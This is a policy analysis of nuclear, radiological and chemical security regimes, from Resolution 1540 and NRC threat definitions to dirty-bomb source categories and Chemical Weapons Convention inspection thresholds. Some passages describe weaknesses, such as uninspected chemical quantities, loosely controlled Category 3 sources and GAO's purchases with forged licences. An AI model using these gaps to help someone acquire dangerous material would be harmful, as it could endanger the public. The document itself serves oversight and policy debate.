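Guards and fences cannot stop a supplier from selling the means to make new nuclear material. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch firm that served Urenco, a European enrichment company, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. He ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, and his network later supplied Libya with centrifuges and a bomb design. In October 2003 Western governments had a Libya-bound ship diverted and found centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory on board. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day.

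President George W. Bush had asked the Security Council in September 2003 for a resolution on the spread of such weapons, and Khan's exposure made the proposal hard to oppose. The Council adopted it as Resolution 1540 in April 2004. Khan was a private seller whose known customers were governments, not the terrorist buyer many people associate with the resolution. The resolution addresses both private sellers and terrorist buyers, because the export controls it requires apply to brokers and shippers whoever the buyer is. Malaysia had no comprehensive law on strategic exports until 2010, six years after the resolution.

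By August 2025, 185 states had sent a first report on what they were doing to carry out the resolution, and eight had not, according to the UN. States had sent 539 reports in total, or about three per reporting state in 21 years, and only two states had sent additional information in the latest period. By November 2025, 156 states had named an official as their point of contact, according to another UN count.

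These figures measure what governments report, and a government can describe an export law accurately without employing anyone who could recognise a centrifuge part at the border. The Council committee that oversees the resolution cannot inspect countries. It relies mostly on reviews, training and matching states that need help with states that offer it. The UN reported that Sierra Leone and South Korea stressed the need for technical assistance at a Council meeting in 2025. South Korea also asked whether the committee's template for assessing each country, last revised in 2017, had kept up with new technology.

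The United States had to deliver the committee's annual briefing in March 2026 because the Council had not yet appointed that year's committee chairs, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. By then the committee had published its first reference guide on export controls. Use of the guide is voluntary. The next comprehensive review is due in 2027.

### Who must stop which attacker

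At the level of a single plant, the central document is the design basis threat, which defines the adversary that the operator must be able to defend against. Countries differ in the details, but the usual procedure has five steps:

1. Intelligence agencies, the police and the nuclear regulator assess who might attack a nuclear site in the country and what those people could do.
2. The regulator or another authority turns the assessment into a defined adversary. It specifies the number of attackers, their training, weapons, vehicles and computer skills, and whether they have help from inside. The exact figures are secret.
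3. The operator designs its guard force, barriers and staff vetting to defeat that adversary, and submits a security plan.
4. The regulator inspects the plant and may stage a mock attack.
5. The state takes responsibility for anything stronger, usually through the police or the army, and revises the definition as threats change.

The second step involves more than intelligence, because the operator must pay for more guards if the authority defines a stronger adversary. Defining a weaker one passes more of the risk to the state, which may not have soldiers nearby.

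In the United States, the NRC writes the definition for civilian plants. The public version describes well-trained attackers who may work in several teams, have inside help, use vehicle bombs or attack computer systems. The NRC has separate definitions for sabotage and for the theft of Category I material. It says the focus is on threats from non-state actors.

An older regulation explicitly limits the operator's duty. Section 50.13, the NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, exempts anyone applying to build or run a reactor from designing it to withstand attacks, including sabotage, by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person". The text dates from September 1967, according to CustomsMobile's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*. It grew out of a dispute over the Turkey Point reactors in Florida,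 whose opponents feared an attack from Cuba. The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts* (2007) extends the same exemption to newer types of licence.

Few regimes divide responsibility by actor so plainly, with the company handling criminals and terrorists and the armed forces handling enemy states. But the words "or other person" make the division less clear, because al-Qaeda was surely an enemy of the United States, though not a government. In practice, the NRC has required plants to defend against terrorists on the ground and left defense against air attacks to the armed forces and aviation authorities. A federal appeals court upheld that choice in 2009.

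The exemption is a reasonable rule for private guards, since no company could hold off an army, but it leaves plants exposed if the state's own defence fails. Russian troops seized Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in March 2022, and no design basis threat for a civilian operator would have prevented it.

### Did the US threat follow the evidence or the budget?

After September 2001, the NRC raised the number of attackers that plants must be able to defeat. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in 2006 and found it generally logical. But NRC staff had softened parts of their draft after the industry objected. The auditors said this made it look as if the NRC had based the changes on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence. The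 NRC also maintained that the threat definition should describe what a private guard force can reasonably be expected to stop, rather than the worst attack terrorists could mount.

That reply is coherent, but it amounts to accepting part of the criticism, because if the standard is what private guards can reasonably do, cost is part of the definition of the threat from the start. The auditors' more useful complaint was that the commissioners had no written criteria for what counted as reasonable, so outsiders could not tell how much cost had influenced their decisions.

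The test results are public in outline. By 1998 the NRC had staged mock attacks at 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of those 57 the attackers got far enough to cause a simulated meltdown (Lyman 2026, *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*). In 2005 Congress required an exercise at each plant at least once every three years. Edwin Lyman, who has campaigned on reactor security for decades, says that 5 to 10 per cent of plants now fail each year. That is a large improvement, even allowing for differences between the old tests and the new.

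In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that the agency would stop leading force-on-force exercises by 2028. Plant owners will run them while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Lyman calls the decision legally dubious and expects owners to choose scenarios they can win. The NRC (2026) responds that it will still review and approve the scenarios, and that plants must meet the same requirements as before. Approval is a safeguard against easy tests, but it gives the NRC less control than writing the scenarios itself.

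The rule the NRC proposed in June 2026 goes further. It would remove the minimum of ten armed responders per plant and let an owner rely entirely on the police if the Commission agreed beforehand. Today a plant's guards must prevent serious damage to the reactor core and sabotage of its used fuel. The proposed rule would let the owner show instead that no attack would expose the public to more than a set dose of radiation. Lyman objects that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as bad as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage.

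The NRC justifies a dose limit by arguing that some new reactors have no conventional core to damage and that existing plants could comply by protecting their cores as they do now. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the old rules reflected "the threats and technologies of the past" (NRC 2026). The agency estimates net savings of about $45 million to $52 million a year, including the effects of changes to drug testing and other matters. That is less than $1 million per site, since the United States has more than 50 nuclear power sites.

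The rule does not seem to be final. The NRC extended the comment period in July. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) reports that a separate licensing rule, completed in October, was the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the executive order that prompted both rules.

### What thieves and smugglers have been caught with

The best public record of nuclear theft is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. From 1993 to 2025 it logged 4,626 incidents in which nuclear or other radioactive material was outside regulatory control. Of these, 359, or nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The motive was unclear in another 24 per cent. Nuclear material was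 involved in 14 per cent of incidents. Most of the rest involved radioactive sources from industry and medicine, and contaminated goods such as scrap metal.

States reported 236 incidents for 2025, up from 147 for 2024, with 34 states reporting in 2025. The IAEA attributes the rise to late reporting of older cases, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Of the 2024 incidents, three likely involved trafficking or malicious use, and the motive in 21 was unclear (IAEA, 2025).

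Most seizures of weapons-usable material involved grams. The last to involve kilograms were in 1994, when police in St Petersburg and Prague each recovered a little under 3 kg of highly enriched uranium. The two seizures together contained about 5 kg of uranium-235, enough to be classed as Category I material but only a fifth of a significant quantity.

Most traffickers were opportunists with poor planning and little technical skill, though a few cases in the past decade looked better organised. This is only mildly reassuring, because the database covers just the incidents that someone noticed and a government chose to report, and the IAEA does not know how many sales have succeeded. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, points out that in nearly all the known seizures of highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the owner had not reported the material missing.

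### Could a terrorist group build a bomb?

Bunn and his colleagues argue that a capable group could probably make a crude nuclear bomb if it had the nuclear material. They cite a 1977 study by the US Office of Technology Assessment, an advisory body to Congress, which concluded that a small group without access to classified research could possibly build one. No such group could make the material itself, so it would have to steal or buy it. At least two groups, al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, have tried to acquire nuclear weapons.

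In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), Bunn calculated the risk from the number of capable groups, how often each tries to get nuclear material, and its chances of succeeding, building a bomb and delivering it. His illustrative inputs gave a 29 per cent chance of a nuclear terrorist attack somewhere in the world within ten years, or about 3.4 per cent a year. The average estimate in a 2005 survey of specialists by US Senator Richard Lugar was also 29 per cent. In 2004 Graham Allison, also at Harvard, had judged an attack on America within a decade more likely than not.

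John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks such figures are far too high. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010) he lists twenty tasks that a group would have to complete, such as finding corrupt insiders, avoiding police stings, recruiting skilled technicians and keeping the whole project secret for months. If the group had an even chance at each, its chance of completing all twenty would be:

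(1/2)²⁰ ≈ 1 in 1 million

If the chance at each is one in three, the overall chance falls to about 1 in 3.5 billion. Mueller also notes that al-Qaeda seems to have spent little on weapons of mass destruction. Files on one of its computers in Afghanistan showed a research budget of $2,000 to $4,000 for them, mostly for crude chemical work.

Other sceptics doubt particular routes to a bomb. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2013 that a government would not give terrorists a weapon, because investigators would probably trace the attack back to that government. Michael Levi took a middle position in *On Nuclear Terrorism* (2007). He accepted that a group might succeed, but thought that imperfect defences at many stages could be strong in combination, because plotters would have to get past all of them.

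Mueller's multiplication assumes that the twenty tasks are independent, but they are surely connected. A group disciplined enough to recruit good technicians in secret is also more likely to avoid a police sting. If the twenty tasks amounted to only five independent ones, a group with even odds on each would have a 1 in 32 chance of success, or about 3 per cent, per attempt. Bunn's result is just as sensitive to his guess about how often capable groups make a serious attempt, and the record contains two such groups in over thirty years.

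The lack of an attack so far is some evidence against Allison's estimate but hardly any against Bunn's, which implied a 71 per cent chance of no attack in the first decade and about a 50 per cent chance of none in the two decades to 2026. Security also improved over the period, so it may be wrong to assume a constant annual risk.

The two estimates lead to very different budgets. Suppose that a crude bomb would kill 100,000 people, that one group makes an attempt each year, and that a government will spend $10 million to prevent one expected death, which is near the figure US regulators use. Bunn's estimate of 3.4 per cent a year means 3,400 expected deaths annually, so a programme that halved the risk would be worth $17 billion a year. Mueller's estimate of one in a million means 0.1 expected deaths a year, so the same programme would be worth $500,000 a year.

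Bunn wants governments to spend first on securing or removing nuclear material, because the later stages of a bomb plot are small and hard to find. Mueller mainly objects to the much more expensive policies that leaders justify by the fear of a nuclear attack, above all the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Neither disputes that the best way to stop a plot is to keep the plotters from getting the material. Removing material is also easier to justify on a tight budget than guarding it indefinitely, since a site that has given up its highly enriched uranium no longer needs Category I protection. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counts 22 countries with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, down from more than 50 in the early 1990s.

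## Radioactive sources: the dispute over the dirty bomb

No amount of stolen caesium-137 or cobalt-60 can produce a nuclear explosion. That requires a fast chain reaction, in which each atom that splits makes others split, and only a few materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, can sustain one. Caesium-137 and cobalt-60 only decay, at a rate nobody can change. A dirty bomb uses an ordinary explosive to scatter such material, and the explosive supplies all the force of the blast. The blast may kill people nearby. The radioactive material can raise survivors' risk of cancer and make streets and buildings unusable until someone cleans or demolishes them.

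As far as the public record shows, nobody has set off a dirty bomb in an attack, so regulators have to predict the harm. In the United States, two federal bodies have disagreed for years about which harms to count. The NRC, which regulates radioactive material as well as nuclear plants, bases its security rules on the deaths and injuries that radiation would cause directly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, wants it to include deaths during an evacuation, cleanup costs and wider economic losses. If the NRC agreed, it would probably have to tighten security for many smaller sources that now get only basic protection.

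### How the IAEA ranks sources

Most radioactive sources are metal capsules no larger than a fingernail. Hospitals use them to treat cancer, factories to sterilise medical instruments, and oil companies to examine the rock around a well.

The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories, separate from the three categories of nuclear material in the physical protection convention. The ranking starts from the D-value ("D" for dangerous), the activity at which a source of a given isotope could permanently injure someone if not properly controlled.

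danger ratio = activity of the source ÷ D-value

| Category | Danger ratio | Contact with the unshielded source | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 or more | Permanent injury within minutes | Sterilising medical supplies |
| 2 | 10 to under 1,000 | Death or permanent injury within hours to days | Checking welds |
| 3 | 1 to under 10 | Permanent injury within days to weeks | Examining oil wells |
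| 4 and 5 | Under 1 | Permanent injury unlikely | Portable gauges |

Caesium-137 has a D-value of 2.7 curies (one curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second). A caesium-137 source is therefore in Category 3 from 2.7 curies, Category 2 from 27 and Category 1 from 2,700.

A 1987 accident in the Brazilian city of Goiânia showed that a radioactive source can do serious harm without an attack. Two people found an abandoned medical machine containing 1,400 curies of caesium-137, took the caesium out and shared it among several families. None of them knew what it was, and some rubbed it on their skin or ate with contaminated hands. Four people died and 20 needed hospital treatment, according to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2019). Health workers checked 112,000 people and found 249 contaminated. The accident also contaminated 85 houses, and the clean-up produced 3,500 cubic metres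 of radioactive waste.

By activity, the Goiânia source belonged in Category 2, because its 1,400 curies were about 519 times the D-value of 2.7 curies. The category is a fair guide to the four deaths, since the victims handled the caesium, but it is of little use for predicting the contamination of the 85 houses, because a D-value does not measure how much ground a source can contaminate or the cost of cleanup.

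In September 2003 the United States and other countries endorsed the IAEA's non-binding Code of Conduct on the Safety and Security of Radioactive Sources. The code covers Categories 1 to 3, but the national register it asks each government to keep need only include Categories 1 and 2. Both sides of the American dispute can therefore appeal to the IAEA. The US security rule takes its thresholds from the code, according to the NRC's *10 CFR Part 37*. But one international expert at GAO's 2018 meeting of 18 specialists was surprised that the United States had no extra security measures for Category 3, because IAEA guidance includes some.

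### Which harms the NRC counts

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered extra security for the larger sources, and in 2013 it combined these orders into one rule. The rule covers Category 1 and 2 quantities of 16 isotopes. Licence holders must vet staff, detect intruders and report each source to a national tracking system. Sellers must check a buyer's licence with a regulator or in an official database. Holders of Category 3 sources must lock them up in storage, watch them in use and keep an inventory, but are exempt from the stricter rules.

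The NRC's criteria date from 2004, when its staff proposed judging a source by the "prompt fatalities" it could cause, meaning deaths from radiation within a few months. The staff said other criteria, such as land contamination, might be worth adding. In January 2005 the commissioners approved the fatality criterion and told staff not to develop standards for land or economic losses on their own. The NRC now also counts deterministic effects, which are injuries, such as skin damage and sterility, that follow directly from a high enough dose.

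The commissioners have had several chances to add economic damage to their criteria. In 2010 a federal task force chaired by the NRC recommended that the government take such damage into account. The NRC reviewed the question again after the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and in 2013 the commissioners kept their criteria unchanged. In 2014 the NRC described including economic harm as "a significant change in NRC's underpinning assumptions for safety and security". GAO could not establish why the commissioners had ruled it out. The law seems to permit it, since the section the NRC used for its post-2001 orders allows it to minimise danger to "life or property".

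GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2024) reports that two other federal agencies do count economic harm. One is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, which pays for security upgrades and helps hospitals replace caesium machines. The other is a Department of Homeland Security office that works on weapons of mass destruction. That office thinks a dirty bomb is unlikely to cause any direct radiation casualties, whichever category of source it contains. It also thinks an attacker is more likely to use Category 3 material than anything larger, because it is more plentiful and less well protected.

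The three agencies largely agree about the attacker. The Homeland Security office considers lone offenders and domestic extremists the most likely people in the country to seek a dirty bomb, and employees with access to the material the most likely to use one. In April 2019 an employee of an Arizona company stole three radioactive sources, intending to release their contents in public. Such attackers are much weaker than the trained teams in the design basis threat for nuclear plants, and would probably take whatever was within reach.

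### What the Sandia studies found

GAO relies heavily on two studies by Sandia National Laboratories, a US government weapons laboratory, that modelled a dirty bomb in New York City. The 2017 study used a Category 1 quantity of radioactive material, and the 2018 study used a Category 3 quantity of the same material.

| Estimated result | Category 1 bomb | Category 3 bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt deaths from radiation | 0 | 0 |
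| People evacuated | 195,000 | 102,000 |
| Deaths from the evacuation | 1,500 | 800 |
| People relocated | 14,000 | 12,000 |
| Loss to the US economy | $30 billion | $24 billion |

If even a dirty bomb made with a Category 1 source would kill nobody promptly by radiation, the NRC's own test gives no reason to guard Category 1 sources against that use, as one specialist at GAO's meeting pointed out. The NRC does have another reason to guard them, but it doesn't involve a dirty bomb. Someone could hide a large, unshielded source where people sit or work, and the radiation could kill them. That threat supports drawing the line at Category 2.

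If the economic figures are right, they are even stronger evidence against that line. A Category 1 quantity is at least 100 times as radioactive as a Category 3 quantity of the same isotope, yet in Sandia's models it does only a quarter more damage. Part of the similarity may come from the method, because Sandia did not have the time or money to analyse the smaller bomb as fully as the larger one and scaled some results down from the first study. Neither study gave a range of uncertainty.

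Sandia extrapolated the evacuation deaths from Fukushima, where moving people out killed many more than radiation did. It assumed that frail people, rather than people in traffic accidents, would be the most likely to die. In both scenarios about one evacuee in 130 dies, so the death toll depends almost entirely on how many people leave.

One of GAO's specialists thought the damage estimates might be too low. New York has good emergency plans and many modern buildings with replaceable facades, which make cleanup easier. Residents may also demand a cleaner city than the federal standards in the model require. A 2021 report by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine supported GAO's broader point, finding that even releases too small to cause direct radiation injury could do serious and lasting economic harm.

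### The NRC's replies

The NRC mainly objects that GAO considered only the consequences of an attack, when risk also depends on whether anyone wants to carry one out and could get the material. In 2017 an NRC working group found no evidence that adversaries were interested in stealing Category 3 sources. The NRC also says GAO ignored the police, intelligence agencies and emergency services that would help prevent an attack or limit its effects. GAO answers that the NRC itself accepts that a credible general threat exists, and that GAO's investigations have repeatedly found weaknesses in the controls.

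The NRC replies that evacuation deaths are unlikely if people follow federal advice, which is to go indoors after a dirty bomb and stay there. The NRC also rejects the comparison with Fukushima, where an earthquake and tsunami had wrecked the roads and overwhelmed the emergency services before anyone had to leave.

This is a good answer to the figures of 800 and 1,500 deaths, though it relies on frightened people following instructions. One specialist at GAO's meeting expected many people outside the danger area to leave without waiting to hear from the government. Sheltering for a day or two also does little to reduce the economic loss, because the contamination remains afterward.

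The NRC therefore also disputes the size of the contaminated area. Its example is a bomb like those at the 2013 Boston Marathon with two Category 3 sources attached. The NRC expects that the worst contamination would probably cover a small area inside the blast zone, that crews would start cleaning while detectives were still at work, and that the city would remain habitable. A 2017 NRC assessment found that even several hundred Category 3 quantities of one material would not make a dirty bomb "of consequence". Sandia's later research found that a single Category 3 quantity of that material could trigger an evacuation. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the NRC assessed radiation injuries and Sandia assessed contamination.

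The NRC also says that neither it nor other federal agencies reviewed or accepted the Sandia studies, which Sandia wrote for one government programme. But NNSA officials told GAO that NRC staff had commented on the 2017 study's main assumptions, supplied data and attended a briefing on the findings before publication.

Finally, the NRC argues that its rules already protect against economic damage, even though they do not use such damage as a test. It cites the federal task force, which reported in 2018 that agencies were already dealing with every significant gap. GAO was not persuaded, because the NRC chairs the task force and every task force report since 2006 has reached that conclusion. The NRC staff's *Response to 2019 GAO Materials Security Audit* concluded that GAO had relied on "faulty assumptions" about a dirty bomb attack.

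The NRC says it will impose any measure necessary for security regardless of cost. For other measures, it weighs the cost, including the effect on medical treatment and on inspections of roads and bridges. In 2017 its staff estimated the cost of adding Category 3 sources and licences to the national databases. In 2023 prices, the estimate was about $11 million initially and $1.7 million a year afterwards, or about $27 million over ten years by GAO's calculation. The staff concluded that the risk did not justify the expense, but they did not quantify the benefits.

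A rough calculation shows how much depends on the damage estimate:

$27 million ÷ $24 billion ≈ 1 in 900

If Sandia's $24 billion damage estimate is right, the databases would repay their $27 million cost by lowering the chance of one attack over ten years by about a tenth of a percentage point. If the damage were only $150 million, they would have to lower that chance by 18 percentage points, which is hard to believe for an attack that has never happened. The databases still look cheap if Sandia's estimate is ten times too high. This does not show that applying the full security rule to every Category 3 source would be cheap, because the $27 million does not include guards, alarms or staff vetting.

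### The Seattle leak

In May 2019, a month after GAO published its criticism, a real leak provided some evidence on cost. An NNSA subcontractor accidentally cut into a caesium source at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. About 1.25 curies escaped and spread through the building via the ventilation system and lift shafts. This was about 0.46 of the D-value of 2.7 curies, which made it a Category 4 quantity, too small to cause permanent injury under the IAEA's ranking.

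The building stayed closed until April 2021. The leak disrupted more than 80 research programmes, and more than 200 researchers and laboratory staff had to move. Some could not find another laboratory and had to look for jobs elsewhere. NNSA put the total cost, including cleaning and rebuilding, at $156 million.

A small release can be very expensive, and the Seattle release is better evidence of this than a model is. It does not confirm the $24 billion estimate, which is about 150 times the cost in Seattle. The caesium also escaped inside a research building with shared ventilation, and a bomb in the street would spread it differently. But the NRC's criteria would count the harm at Harborview as close to nothing, which is difficult to defend to the people who lost their laboratories.

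### The licence tests and the rule that failed

GAO has also tested how hard it is to buy radioactive material. In 2016 its investigators obtained a real licence for a fictitious company, altered it and got sellers to promise them Category 3 sources that would have added up to a Category 2 quantity. In 2022 they used forged licences to buy a Category 3 quantity from two American sellers. These tests answer part of the NRC's objection about vulnerability, but they do not show that any terrorist has tried this.

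GAO wanted the NRC to require sellers to confirm every Category 3 licence with a regulator. The NRC's staff had advised against this in 2017, but in December 2021 the commissioners told them to draft such a rule anyway. After the 2022 test, the NRC agreed that the weakness called for timely action. The staff delivered the draft in December 2022. In March 2024 the commissioners split 2–2, with the fifth seat empty, so the NRC never proposed the rule. The draft would not have put Category 3 sources into the tracking system, a step the commissioners had declined to pursue in 2021.

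GAO also objects to the NRC's single-barrier test, which adds sources together only if breaching one barrier would give access to them all. Some oil-well companies keep several Category 3 sources in one storage area, each in its own locked container, so the stricter rules don't apply even if the total reaches a Category 2 quantity. The NRC reviewed the test in 2016 and kept it.

By September 2024 the NRC had not carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations on radioactive sources that GAO had made to it since 2012, while the other agencies had completed all but one of theirs. GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the NRC to count economic harm, track Category 3 sources and require licence checks. In a June 2026 letter, *Priority Open Recommendations* (2026), GAO reminded the NRC's chairman that the agency had still not made its licences harder to forge, and repeated its advice to Congress on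 Category 3 sources. The NRC generally responds to GAO's recommendations, and GAO credited it in the same letter with carrying out all those it had received five years earlier.

Other programmes cover some of the remaining risk. NNSA collects unwanted sources, including Category 3 ones, and offers tracking devices for sources that companies move around. This work is most useful for preventing another accident like Goiânia, which began with an unattended machine. Homeland Security pays for police radiation detectors, and in October 2023 officers in Houston used theirs to find four sources that someone had dumped in a scrapyard. But accepting NNSA's help is voluntary, and detectors are useful only after a source has left its owner's control.

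### The 2026 proposal for Categories 1 and 2

In April 2026 the NRC proposed to loosen the rules for the larger sources, as part of a review of all its regulations that President Trump had ordered in 2025. The United States has about 80,000 Category 1 and 2 quantities of radioactive material, according to the NRC (2026). The main changes are:

| Present requirement | Proposed change | NRC's reason |
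|---|---|---|
| Reinvestigate staff with unescorted access every ten years | Remove | No employer has revoked anyone's access because of a reinvestigation |
| Check weekly that Category 2 material is still there | Remove | Staff handle many of these devices daily and would notice a loss |
| Train security staff every year | Every three years, and after significant changes | Less burden on licence holders |
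| Coordinate with local police every year | Every three years, and after changes that make theft or sabotage easier | Annual contact is unnecessary if nothing has changed |
| Run a programme to maintain and test alarms | Remove | Other rules already require working detection |
| Keep backup communications | Remove | Other rules already require monitoring and response |

Some of the NRC's reasons are sound. For example, it would also let companies immobilise a vehicle carrying a source by taking the key, because most modern vehicles will not start without the right electronic key.

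The changes that affect insiders are harder to justify. The NRC introduced the weekly check to limit how long an employee's theft could go unnoticed. The NRC now relies on the staff who use a device every day to notice that it is missing, but one of them may be the thief. The record on reinvestigations is also short, because the requirement took effect in 2013 and works on a ten-year cycle, so most employees can have gone through it only once. However, one of GAO's specialists said that people can become radicalised within months, and a check every ten years would probably miss that.

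Users and outside analysts have asked the NRC to keep parts of the present rule. The American College of Radiology supports contacting the police every three years instead of annually and dropping the weekly check, but wants annual training to continue, according to its *CMS Finalizes Practice Expense Methodology Change*. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation in this area, recommends in *Right-Sizing Nuclear Materials Security* that the NRC keep annual training, annual contact with the police and backup communications, but replace the ten-year reinvestigations with random checks during inspections.

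The proposal would not extend the stricter rules to Category 3, and it was not final as of 1 September 2026. In March the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks the NRC's rulemaking, listed the final rule for 26 November. The September edition of its *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) moved the date to 31 March 2027.

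## Chemicals: tonnage thresholds, chlorine and small attacks

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, counts any amount of any poison as a weapon if someone means to use it as one. Routine inspections begin only at set quantities, which for some industrial chemicals means 200 tonnes a year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections for 193 member states.

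The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had good reason to make the ban broader than the inspections. Waterworks, farms and plastics factories use toxic chemicals in huge amounts, and inspectors could not check every holding. But a ban limited to poisons made specifically as weapons would leave out chlorine, which disinfects drinking water and which the German army released at Ypres in 1915 in the first large lethal gas attack.

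### A ban that depends on purpose

The ban uses a general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. The treaty text, published by the OPCW, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement.

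The condition about quantity gives investigators something they can check without knowing a commander's intent, because they can count cylinders of chlorine. An artillery unit would struggle to justify having fifty, whereas a waterworks could do so easily.

In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer. The agent was not on the convention's lists, but the ban already covered it. Members added Novichok agents to the lists the following year.

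### Inspections that depend on lists and tonnage

The lists, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors go. Schedule 1 covers agents with hardly any peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 chemicals that industry makes in bulk. Each also includes precursors, the ingredients of toxic chemicals. Separate rules apply to plants that make unlisted organic (carbon-based) chemicals, because some of them could switch to making weapons.

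| Chemicals | Examples | Declare above, per year | Routine inspection above, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas, ricin | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2, the incapacitant BZ | BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, other toxic chemicals | Amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, precursors | Various | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
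| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes per site, or 30 tonnes per plant of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

Inspections start at exactly ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and at less than seven times for Schedule 3. NACWC's *Thresholds*, a guide from India's national authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, gives ten times as a rule of thumb. A country may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Ricin is on that schedule although it comes from a plant, and the Biological Weapons Convention also bans its hostile use.

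Inspections are also lighter at Schedule 3 plants. Inspectors give five days' notice and stay for up to 24 hours, compared with two days' notice and up to 96 hours for Schedule 2. At a Schedule 2 site, they must check that nobody has diverted the chemical to a banned use. At a Schedule 3 site, they check the declaration and that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 agents, but they do not have to trace where the declared chemical went. Only producers declare Schedule 3 chemicals, so a factory that buys and uses 1,000 tonnes of one declares nothing to the OPCW.

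The treaty also limits the number of inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites combined:

yearly limit = 3 + 5 per cent of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20

A hypothetical country with 100 such sites would receive at most eight inspections a year. One with 400 sites would reach the maximum of 20, so inspectors would visit the average site once every 20 years.

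If a government suspects another of cheating, it can demand a challenge inspection at any site, declared or not. No government did so in the convention's first 28 years.

### Built for arsenals

The treaty contains no explanation of its thresholds, but they make most sense as a safeguard against military arsenals. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of that stock in July 2023. A government that wanted to rebuild even a small part of such an arsenal would need large plants and a steady supply of ingredients, and would find it hard to stay below the thresholds. The treaty's definition of a weapons plant fits the same purpose, because it excludes any facility that can make less than a tonne a year.

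The best-known attacks since the treaty was negotiated have used far less. A cult released a few kilograms of sarin in Tokyo in 1995. The Salisbury attackers carried their nerve agent in a perfume bottle, and the agent left in it killed Dawn Sturgess four months later. The Syrian air force dropped chlorine one or two cylinders at a time, each holding well under a tonne.

Producers of a Schedule 3 chemical must file a declaration only if they make more than 30 tonnes a year, which is thousands of times the weight of the sarin used in the Tokyo subway attack. The comparison is rough because Schedule 3 chemicals are much less toxic than nerve agents, but a criminal could still divert a lethal amount from a plant that the OPCW doesn't know about.

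### Aum Shinrikyo

The Tokyo attackers belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, which grew out of a yoga studio in the 1980s. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that by 1995 the group had about 10,000 members in Japan, about two dozen properties, offices in three other countries and a military helicopter bought from the former Soviet Union. It employed many scientists and invested an estimated $30 million in chemical weapons, according to NCJRS, a US government library on criminal justice. Few terrorist groups have come closer to the well-funded adversary that high-end controls are designed to stop.

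The cult's biological programme failed. In 1990 members drove trucks around Tokyo spraying a liquid that they believed contained botulinum toxin. Their targets included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and Narita airport. Researchers led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, later interviewed imprisoned members and estimated that the cult had made 450 tonnes of the liquid. It harmed nobody. One member reportedly fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but did not become ill. In 1993 the cult released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo, which also harmed nobody because it had only a harmless vaccine strain.

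Sarin worked better. In June 1994 the cult attacked the city of Matsumoto, where three judges were hearing a case against it. The attack injured hundreds and killed eight people, one of whom died years later, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo underground. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*.

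Analysts draw opposite lessons from this. One is that money is not enough to cause mass casualties. If the $30 million estimate is right, Aum spent about $1.4 million for each of its 21 sarin deaths, and it fell far short of the apocalypse it wanted to start. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) includes Graham Allison's forecast among the later predictions of mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons, and no such attack had happened by the time the review appeared.

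A group can also kill with amounts that an industrial control system would hardly detect. Danzig thought chemical weapons were a more realistic option for terrorists than biological ones. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes practical skill, whereas with chemicals a properly trained person can "follow the recipe". Bleek adds that Aum failed partly because it was careless, and a later group might be more careful.

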